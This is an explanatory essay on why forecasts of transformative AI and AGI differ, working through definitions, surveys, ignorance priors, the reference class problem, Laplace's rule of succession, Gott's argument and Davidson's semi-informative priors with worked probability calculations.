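# How ignorance priors and reference class choice drive disagreement about transformative AI

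## What is being forecast, and what priors and reference classes are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Academics, forecasting platforms, research institutes and AI companies publish estimates of when it, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive, and their estimates differ by decades. Part of the difference comes from the evidence they look at, but a good part comes from two choices they make before looking at any evidence: how probable they consider the event, and which past events they compare it with.

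*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability. Some heads of leading AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date of about 2033. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

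Two later forecasts from 2026 are just as far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely, so the experts' median implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, barring a deliberate slowdown. The six months of additional evidence available by then hardly account for a difference of twenty years.

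### Transformative AI, AGI and the stages between them

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when it produced several of the best-known forecasts. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he defined it as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", by which he mainly meant systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. The definition is based on the AI's consequences and leaves open what kind of machine would bring them about.

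The many definitions of AGI are based on ability instead. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and Sarma and colleagues adopted a similar definition. In his forecast, Tom Davidson uses the term for programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

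80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from a careers advice charity, argues that the Metaculus question's criteria are too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. They include robotics, which lags, so a system that could do any remote job might still fail them. But they don't test whether a system can carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so one that passed might be unable to do most remote jobs. Wording alone can change forecasts a lot, as the 69-year gap between the two medians in the 2023 survey suggests.

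Forecasts can also refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date people use it widely and the date it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across manufacturing trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could therefore both be right. However, the old lags may not hold for software. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

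Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give an earlier date than the panel, even though they set a higher bar for skill. The system they think may arrive before 2028 would have to outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks, whereas the panel's standard is a 90th-percentile professional. The panel's question also requires a commercial product at a bounded cost, but those conditions seem unlikely to add two decades.

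### Whether it has already happened

Many forecasts start from the observation that people have tried to build AGI and have not yet succeeded. Until recently nobody needed to argue for that. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that people had succeeded. They wrote that, by "reasonable standards", generally intelligent systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They used a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) replied that this definition fails because a large enough look-up table could in principle do the tasks too.

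The claim reached a wider public in September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation that runs the benchmark had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

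Much of the disagreement comes from conflating how general a system is with how capable it is. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser observed that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. If generality is the only test, AGI arrived several years ago, which is the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed the term before companies adopted it, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power to learn than today's models do.

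The choice of definition matters to forecasters who count the years of failure so far, because they need a definition that has not yet been met. Agüera y Arcas's definition was met years ago, but one based on economic effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has not been. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists, so the answer depends partly on how the panellists interpret the criteria at the time.

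### How forecasters arrive at a date

Sarma and colleagues sort the quantitative methods into four families, each with its own weakness. Surveys reach people who know the technology, but those people have no track record of forecasting AGI. One analysis of a small set of old predictions found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. Forecasts on crowd platforms such as Metaculus change faster and have a good record on short-range questions. But the questions must have checkable answers, which requires a narrower definition of AGI. That definition is easier to meet, so the forecast dates are probably too early for broader notions of AGI.

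Other forecasters work from physical quantities. Some models estimate how much computing power AGI would need, often by analogy with the brain, and project when that much will be available. The modeller must state every assumption, but estimates of the brain's computing power vary by factors of ten or more, and modest changes in the inputs can move the result by decades. Extrapolating a measured trend, such as the growth of computing power or test scores, avoids the analogy but assumes the trend will continue.

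The review also treats investment as an implied forecast, with large technology firms spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. This forecast is weak because the firms that spend the most are often those that make the boldest predictions, and a firm may spend heavily only because it fears that a rival will develop transformative AI first.

Forecast dates have moved earlier under all these methods. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020, and the survey median for machines that outperform humans at every task fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent. But the methods are probably less independent than that, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all watch the same AI releases and read one another's work.

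Even with the definitions set aside, the reviewers found that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The reviewers trace this to disputes over whether scaling up present methods will suffice, how fast new abilities will spread through the economy, and how much AI will speed up AI research. None of these questions has a settled answer, so a forecaster has to choose a starting point.

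### Priors, evidence and base rates

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a stated body of evidence into account. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

One of Karnofsky's examples is a founder who says her startup will be the next Google. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one startup in 10,000 becomes a giant, and that hers has doubled its revenue five years running, which 80% of future giants do and only 1% of other startups do. This evidence is 80 times likelier if she is right, so an investor who starts at odds of 1 to 9,999 would end at 80 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.8%. A second investor who sees the same accounts and gives them the same weight as evidence, but starts at one in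 100 (odds of 1 to 99), would end at 80 to 99, or about 45%.

The investor may have arrived at one in 100 by considering only startups that a leading venture fund had backed. A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case, and the base rate is the frequency of the outcome within that class. The true base rate could be one in 10,000 for all startups and one in 100 for those backed by a leading fund.

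Strong enough evidence overwhelms such differences. If a future giant were a million times more likely than other companies to have these accounts, both investors would end up at 99% or above. Priors matter most when there is little evidence or people cannot agree on how much it should count, and both tend to be true for an event without precedent.

### Starting from ignorance

Someone without a base rate might try to start from an ignorance prior, one that favours no possibility over another. The traditional method is the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. This works well for a die, but it runs into problems when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities.

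The standard illustration, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made famous, is a factory that produces cubes with sides of up to one metre. A buyer who knows nothing else wants to estimate the chance that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. If she spreads her probability evenly over lengths, the chance is 1/2. But she is equally ignorant of the area of a face, which can be anything up to one square metre, and a side of half a metre means a face of a quarter of a square metre. Spreading her probability evenly over areas gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8, although she knows no more about the cubes in one case than in another.

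One fix, which goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is to give equal probability to equal ratios, so that a side between 10 and 20 centimetres is as likely as one between 20 and 40. Lengths, areas and volumes then all give the same answer. But this requires a smallest possible cube, because otherwise the probability would have to be split equally among infinitely many halvings. The choice of minimum is also arbitrary, and it affects the answer. The chance that the side is half a metre or less is 85% if the minimum is one centimetre and 90% if it is one millimetre.

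AI forecasts have the same problem. A forecaster might be sure only that AGI will take between 10 and 1,000 years of research in total. Two different assumptions could then seem neutral. If success is equally likely in every year of that range, the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research is about 9%. If success is as likely between 10 and 100 years as between 100 and 1,000, the chance is 50%.

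### One case, many classes

Counting past cases requires choosing which cases to count, even though it looks safer than reasoning from ignorance because frequencies are facts. The logician John Venn illustrated the problem in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, belongs to both classes and countless others, and these two frequencies support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

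Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class problem its modern form, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen if records of them existed. Without such records, Reichenbach thought, no formal rule settles the matter, and the only option is to collect more data. This advice is not much use for AGI, because the narrowest class has one member, the attempt to build AGI, and its outcome is what is being forecast. Every wider class adds statistics by including cases that are less alike.

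Philosophers long treated this as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects nearly every account of probability. He argued that the main rivals to the frequency account, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, either face a version of the same problem or avoid it by constraining belief so little that they no longer explain why probability should guide anyone's actions. He thinks part of the problem is solved by accepting that probabilities are always relative to some condition, since Smith can then have one probability of benefiting as an Englishman and another as a consumptive without contradiction. The practical problem remains, because Smith still has to decide which probability to act on.

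Karnofsky ran into the problem when he asked how sceptical to be of the idea that this is the most important century in history. He put the chance at 15% to 30%. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance drops below 1 in 10 million. But if the most important century is the one in which a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation is founded, and that will happen within the next 1,000 centuries, each of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The prior therefore varies by a factor of 10,000 depending on which centuries are counted. Even the highest of these priors was about a hundred times lower than his estimate, so he had to justify the difference with evidence that this century is unusual.

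The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called predicting from the details of the case at hand the "inside view", and predicting from how similar cases turned out the "outside view". He once belonged to a team that expected to finish a school textbook in about two years, until a member recalled that comparable teams had needed seven or more and that many had never finished. AI forecasters have since used "outside view" to mean many other things as well, which some of them object to. Other teams writing textbooks were the obvious comparison for Kahneman's team, once somebody thought to ask about them. Transformative AI has no equally obvious reference class. It can be compared to other ambitious research goals, earlier technologies such as electricity, or past accelerations of the world economy, and these comparisons give different base rates.

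## Laplace's rule of succession applied to AI

A forecaster who cannot decide what to compare AGI with could use only the record of attempts to build it, all of which have failed so far. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for such cases. He used the example of estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every morning so far. Three sunrises in a row would not justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun rose on 100% of the observed days.

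### Where the formula comes from

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. He applied the principle of indifference to p by giving it a uniform prior, so p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51.

For AGI, a trial can be a year of research. If p were known, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives

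∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

This can also be shown without calculus. Let p be a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Each year, we draw another number the same way and count the year as a success if that number is below p. All n years fail only if p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 1) because each number is equally likely to be the smallest.

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance of n failures gives the chance that m more trials will fail after n have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

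m/(n + m + 1)

For a single further trial, the formula gives 1/(n + 2). Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations and taking the fraction of successes gives the same answer.

### The forecast in 2020 and now

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI in order to show what was wrong with it. AI research is usually said to have begun at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so he counted 64 failed years, with 16 to go until the end of 2036. The formula gives 16/81, or about 20%. (His printed multiplication has one factor too many, but the rounded answer is the same.)

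If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures and there will be ten years left, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 will be 10/81, or about 12%. The denominator is still 81 because each year without AGI adds one failure and leaves one fewer year to go.

The rule also gives a median date. After n failures there is an even chance of success within the next n + 1 years, so the median was 2085 in 2020 and will be 2097 at the end of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus median moved decades earlier. Metaculus users could see what AI systems had learned to do, whereas the only input to Laplace's formula is the number of failed years.

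A reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, in which Davidson later restated his criticisms, raised the related objection that the rule assumes a constant chance of success, while improving technology should make each year's attempt more promising than the last. Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic, but finds it easier to excuse in a calculation that deliberately leaves out all details of AI research, since someone without those details cannot tell how the chance has changed. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it gives people who know those details no reason to ignore them.

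### What the rule would have predicted in 1956

Before any failures, n is zero and the formula becomes m/(m + 1). In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The first-year estimate was too high even on the evidence available then, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that the same reasoning would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, and a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, would collapse within a year.

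These forecasts also depend on how long a trial is, even when the facts about AI are the same. If each trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials and the chance of AGI in that decade is 5/6, or 83%. If each trial lasts one month, the chance is 120/121, or 99%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, trace the problem to the prior. In their example, a seismologist and her assistant have watched an imaginary region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. The seismologist treats the decade as a single failed trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Her assistant treats each year as a failed trial and gets 10/21, or about 48%. They disagree because a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade implies a 1/2 chance of one in any decade before any observations, while a uniform prior on the chance per year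 implies 10/11.

The length of a trial now makes little difference to the AGI forecast. Two-year trials give a 12.2% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026, and monthly trials give 12.5%. The initial optimism still affects the forecast, even after a long record without AGI. Davidson argues that a forecaster who started with a more sensible chance for the first year would also have a lower forecast today.

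### When to start counting

The start date has a much larger effect. Today's AI systems build on work that took off in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Someone who thinks AGI was out of reach before then would count only 14 failures by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the following ten years is then 10/25, or 40%, instead of 12%.

Davidson found a similar spread in his 2020 calculation. Counting from 1800, around the Industrial Revolution, gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, while counting from 2000 gave 43%. He chose 2000 because he estimated that this was about when a billion dollars could first buy the computing power of a human brain.

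*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests starting the count when the event becomes markedly more likely, and averaging several dates if no single moment stands out. Giving 1956 and 2012 equal weight produces 26%. The paper also suggests giving more weight to start dates that make the record less surprising. Laplace's prior gives 14 failures in a row a chance of 1/15 and 70 in a row only 1/71, so this shifts weight towards 2012 and raises the average to 35%. But 2012 gains weight only because the prior makes early success so likely that it favours start dates followed by fewer failed years. The adjustment provides no independent evidence that AGI became feasible in 2012.

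### The Jeffreys prior

A prior that is uniform over p is not uniform over p² or over the odds of success, the same problem that arose with the cubes. Harold Jeffreys devised a general method for choosing priors that gives consistent answers whichever of these quantities the forecaster uses. For a fixed number of trials, it produces a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is concentrated near 0 and 1. As Davidson notes, this fits the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

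The Jeffreys prior is equivalent to starting with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. Failures therefore lower the forecast faster, and after a long run of them the chance for the next year is about half of Laplace's. Replacing Laplace's rule with the Jeffreys prior lowers Davidson's result for 2036 from 20% to 11%. At the end of 2026, the forecast for 2036 will be about 6%, or 23% for someone who counts from 2012. But the early forecasts, 50% for the first year and 82% for the first ten, are hardly more sensible than Laplace's.

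Statisticians also object that the recipe gives different priors for different experimental designs. AGI research resembles an experiment that runs until its first success more than one with a fixed number of trials. The recipe puts so much weight on tiny values of p for that design that no run of failures, however long, yields usable probabilities. Defenders reply that a prior meant to let the data dominate has to depend on what data the experiment can produce, but the 70 observed failures are the same under either design.

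Another prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, uses no imaginary observations. Davidson points out that after a single failed year, it implies AGI will never arrive. The three priors add different numbers of imaginary successes to a record with no real ones: zero for Haldane, a half for Jeffreys and one for Laplace. After many failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is roughly the number of imaginary successes divided by the number of real failures, so doubling the imaginary successes roughly doubles that chance. No observation of AI research bears on how many imaginary successes to use.

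### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at almost the same numbers without mentioning trials. Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, it would stand for another 2 years and 8 months to 24 years, which is between a third of its age at the time and three times that age. The Wall came down 20 years later.

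The general form of the argument gives something that has lasted n years an m/(n + m) chance of ending within the next m years. We can apply this to the period without AGI, taken as 70 years long in 2026. The chance that it ends in the following ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%.

Gott's formula is the same as Laplace's except that it lacks the 1 in the denominator. That 1 represents a single trial, so it adds a year to the total if trials are years and a month if they are months. The added time approaches zero as trials get shorter, which gives Gott's formula as the limit. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit instead of Laplace's rule because it doesn't depend on a unit of time. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) also treats one of Gott's conclusions as mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule, but rejects his arguments for it.

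| Method | First ten years, judged in 1956 | 2027–2036, counting from 1956 | 2027–2036, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, yearly trials | 91% | 12% | 40% |
| Jeffreys, yearly trials | 82% | 6% | 23% |
| Gott | 100% | 12.5% | 42% |

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already applied this kind of distribution to AI, justifying it partly by Laplace's rule. They were forecasting an earlier moment, when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained. They described this as when AI would "start taxiing to the runway", a metaphor quoted in *New Paper*, a notice from MIRI, the research institute that released the work.

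Gott's formula gives absurd results for anything whose normal lifespan is known. Caves gives the example of a stranger celebrating her 50th birthday, who under the formula would have a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. From a list of 24 dogs, he also picked six that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour (Caves 2008, *Predicting future duration from present age*). Gott declined, partly on the grounds that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the full list, young and old. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

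Caves thinks Gott's excuse revealed the flaw. Before anyone looks up a dog's age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. Learning its age rules out the lifespans it has already exceeded but should not change the relative odds of the others. Gott's formula follows only from a prior in which the probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T². Caves accepts that prior for something with no identifiable time scale, but he thinks most human institutions and creations have one.

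In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006) reply that Gott meant the argument only for cases where such information is missing. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for a few minutes and another that has been erupting for years. It seems natural to expect the older eruption to continue for longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that people without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland answer that this may be hard, and that a forecast can be useful in the meantime.

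Even so, the formula can contradict itself. Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, considers two plays, A and B, of which A opened first. The two have been running together for exactly as long as B has been running, so the formula gives their joint run the same chance of lasting any given time as B's run. This implies that A is certain to still be running whenever B is. A similar argument works for AGI. The world has been without AGI for 70 years, and deep learning has been the leading method for about 14, so the combination of the two is also about 14 years old. The formula gives that combination the same chance of lasting as deep learning's lead, which implies that AGI cannot arrive while deep learning is still ahead.

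One of Weatherson's commenters replied that the combination cannot have the same prior as its parts, so forecasters should not apply the formula to both. That removes the contradiction, but forecasters must then decide which description to apply the formula to, and choosing between "no AGI since 1956" and "no AGI since deep learning took over" is the same start-date problem.

People also probably don't ask about AGI at a random moment. Gott warned against using his formula at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Forecasting AGI has become far more popular as AI has improved. If interest keeps growing as AGI approaches, most forecasts will be made close to its arrival, and the formula will underestimate the chance that it arrives soon.

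### Whether any of these priors expresses ignorance

If each year since 1956 counts as one trial, Laplace's prior gave a 1 in 71 chance of 70 years without AGI. Someone who thought in 1956 that the chance was even would have given this outcome about 35 times the probability. A forecaster who gave the two views equal weight in 1956 should now give Laplace's prior less than 3%. The 70 years of failure are therefore strong evidence against the rule's prior.

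Gott's formula has the same problem in a more extreme form, since with no time elapsed it makes success certain within any period, however short. Its defenders can reply that it requires an elapsed time and that its prior assigns only relative weights, but those weights are also optimistic. A prior proportional to 1/T², where T is a project's total duration, makes the project 70 times as likely to take between one and two years as between 70 and 140.

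Other priors that look just as neutral give much lower forecasts. The forecaster in the previous section was sure only that AGI would take between 10 and 1,000 years of research. If she spreads her probability evenly over those years, then after 70 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next ten is about 1%. If she instead gives each doubling of the time equal probability, the chance is about 5%. Her upper limit and the imaginary success in Laplace's rule are both substantive assumptions.

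None of these priors expresses ignorance, and the Laplace, Jeffreys and Gott priors all put heavy weight on AGI being easy. So 12% is too high as an estimate based on the failures alone, but it could still be too low as an overall forecast because it leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do.

The best defence of Laplace's rule is that the prior stops mattering once the record is long enough. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* accepts this for Christianity, because its 2,000-year history is the main reason to expect it to last. Sevilla and Erdil say their version is safe to use once the evidence outweighs the prior, but a poor guide when there was good reason to expect a long wait. Seventy years without AGI is a long record if people could reasonably have expected to solve the problem in ten, but not if it was likely to take several centuries. To judge which is the case,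 a forecaster needs some idea of how long comparable projects have taken.

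## Davidson's semi-informative priors: judging how hard AGI is from other technologies

Laplace's rule takes no account of how long ambitious projects usually take, so Davidson added that information. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual updates on how much effort is going into AI research and whether it has produced AGI. This person knows roughly how science and technology progress, but has never heard of neural networks or chatbots. Davidson calls what this person should believe about the arrival of AGI a "semi-informative prior".

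The calculation has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first unit of effort succeeds, as judged before any failures. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly the estimated chance of success on the next trial falls as failures accumulate. The start date determines when to begin counting failures, and the trial definition determines what counts as one trial. Laplace's rule is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success.

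In the basic version, a trial is a calendar year of sustained research. Davidson also tried defining trials by researchers' work and computing power, which helped raise his estimate for AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 8%, but he derived most of those versions from the yearly one.

### From a first-year chance to a forecast

Virtual successes are the imaginary successes from the previous section, and the first-trial probability is their share of all imaginary observations. If there is one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N therefore implies N − 1 virtual failures.

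Each real failure adds one more. After n failed years, the next year has a 1/(N + n) chance of success and an (N + n − 1)/(N + n) chance of failure. If we multiply the chances of failure for m years in a row, most terms cancel and leave (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). The chance of at least one success in those m years is therefore

m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's preferred value of N is 300. At the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI in that time was 16/379, or 4.2%. With N at 100 it was 16/179, or 8.9%, and with N at 1,000 it was 16/1,079, or 1.5%. All three match the figures he published. If 2026 ends without AGI, the forecasts for the remaining ten years will be 2.6% with N at 300, 5.6% with N at 100 and 0.9% with N at 1,000.

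The forecast no longer depends on the length of a trial, as it did under Laplace's rule in 1956. With one virtual success, the median wait is N − 1 trials, or 299 years. A forecaster who prefers monthly trials can set the median at 3,588 months and get the same 2.6%.

If N is 300, there are 299 virtual failures and 70 real ones, so a judgement about how hard AGI looked in 1956 has about four times as much weight as everything observed since. Seventy years of failure lower the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. The median arrival date was 2255 in 1956 and will be 2395 at the end of 2026, three centuries later than under Laplace's rule.

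This weakens the common argument that AGI is unlikely to come soon because researchers have been trying for decades. Even after 64 years without success, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concludes that a forecast below about 5% must rest mainly on an expectation, formed before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The record also helps little in choosing N. Seventy years without AGI had a 59% chance if N is 100 and a 93% chance if N is 1,000, so the record favours 1,000 by a factor of only 1.6. The years since publication are even weaker evidence, because with N at 300 the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2026 was 1.6%. A better test would be to list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, apply the method to each, and check how many had arrived by each date. Davidson suggested this but left it to future research.

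### Ambitious goals that scientists reached

That leaves other technologies as the main source for N. Davidson thinks the most relevant comparison is with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He counts a technology as feasible if a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades.

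A supplement to Davidson's report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes from several fields. In 1895 physicists did not know that electrons existed, and by 1970 they had the standard model of particle physics. Chemists took 82 years to get from Lavoisier's disputed list of elements to Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1930 nobody knew about the strong nuclear force, and the first nuclear power plant opened 21 years later, in 1951. The list has 11 cases if we count DNA twice, once up to the discovery of how it directs protein production and once up to modern gene editing. These cases took a median of 75 years and a mean of 78.

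If AGI took about as long, its first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50. The supplement uses 1/50 as its optimistic estimate, which implies an even chance of developing AGI within about 50 years of research.

Four of the 11 cases measure how long a working machine took to spread, not how long it took to invent. The steam engine's 148 years run from the first commercial engine in 1712 until steam supplied 80% of American power. Solar power's 136 years end when it supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, and the computer's 70 years end when three billion people were on the internet. The fourth case is the electrification of Britain and the United States. Dropping all four only lowers the median to 69 years.

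A bigger problem is that the list includes only cases that worked, while the attempt to build AGI might have more in common with projects that failed. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives two reasons to think this bias is limited. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field sustains its effort, which it probably wouldn't do for long if the goal were hopeless. Second, most experts think AGI is feasible. The first reason is not very reassuring, because alchemists tried to make gold for centuries.

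The supplement divides the first-trial probability by three to correct for the bias. This factor isn't based on a count of failed projects, so two or ten would be about as easy to defend. The supplement also gives other reasons for caution. AGI may be harder than anything on the list, or may require thousands of specialised systems. AI researchers also announced their goal at the start, and fields may do better when they explore freely instead. Nobody in 1895, for example, was trying to write down the standard model.

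These considerations lead to a conservative estimate of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century of research. The supplement sets a lower limit of 1/3,000, which gives AGI a 3% chance over the same period. It argues that a smaller chance would be overconfident, given how much scientists have achieved in a hundred years.

### Unfinished technologies, past transformations and conjectures

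Davidson also needed to check that the probability for AGI wasn't too high. A method that gives AGI a decent chance should give similar chances to other ambitious technologies, and those chances must not add up to an absurd total. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested candidates including mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead.

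Davidson assumed that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. From this he derived an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. Expecting fewer than 0.25 lowers the limit to 1/300. These limits are roughly right if the ten technologies have been under development for as long as AI. If each started at 1/100 and then failed for 64 years, the expected number of successes in the next decade would be 0.58. If each started at 1/300, it would be 0.27.

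The limit depends heavily on how many technologies are on the list. With thirty instead of ten, and still fewer than 0.5 expected arrivals, it would be about 1/530. Davidson thinks this comparison is highly relevant in principle, but he has very little confidence in the exact numbers.

Past developments that transformed work and society provide another upper limit on the chance of AGI per year. AGI is only one possible cause of the next transformation, so its chance in any year should be lower than the chance of a transformation of any kind. Davidson assumed that there have been two transformations so far, and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gave him a limit of 1/130 per year.

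The assumption about progress greatly affects the result. Two transformations spread evenly over 10,000 years would average one every 5,000 years. But most technological progress is recent, so weighting by progress gives a modern year a much higher probability of a transformation than an ancient one. Davidson concedes that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. He still finds the comparison somewhat informative, partly because it quantifies the common objection that AGI's effects would be too large to be realistic.

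Mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures take to resolve, without selecting them for difficulty. It found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research, and at that rate half would still be open after 118 years. This sample may also be skewed by selection, since a conjecture proved within months has little time to become notable. Davidson still considers this the least informative of his comparisons, because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

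| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative | Chance of AGI, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field | 11 successes, median 75 years | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | Most | 0.3% to 7.8% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two assumed events | Below 1/130 | Somewhat | Below 4.8% |
| Technologies scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Ten assumed, fewer than 0.5 expected in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly | Below 5.6% |
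| Notable mathematical conjectures | Time taken to resolve them | About 1/170 | Least | 4.0% |

The last column applies the formula to each value, with 1956 as the start date and one virtual success.

Davidson combined the four classes by judgment rather than with a formula, and settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

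His central value is the same as the conservative estimate from the scientific successes. Two of the other classes only set upper limits, and the conjectures suggest a higher value. The forecast therefore depends mostly on 11 successes and a rough allowance for the failures. Without the division by three, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would be just as natural a choice, and the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 would be 5.6% instead of 2.6%.

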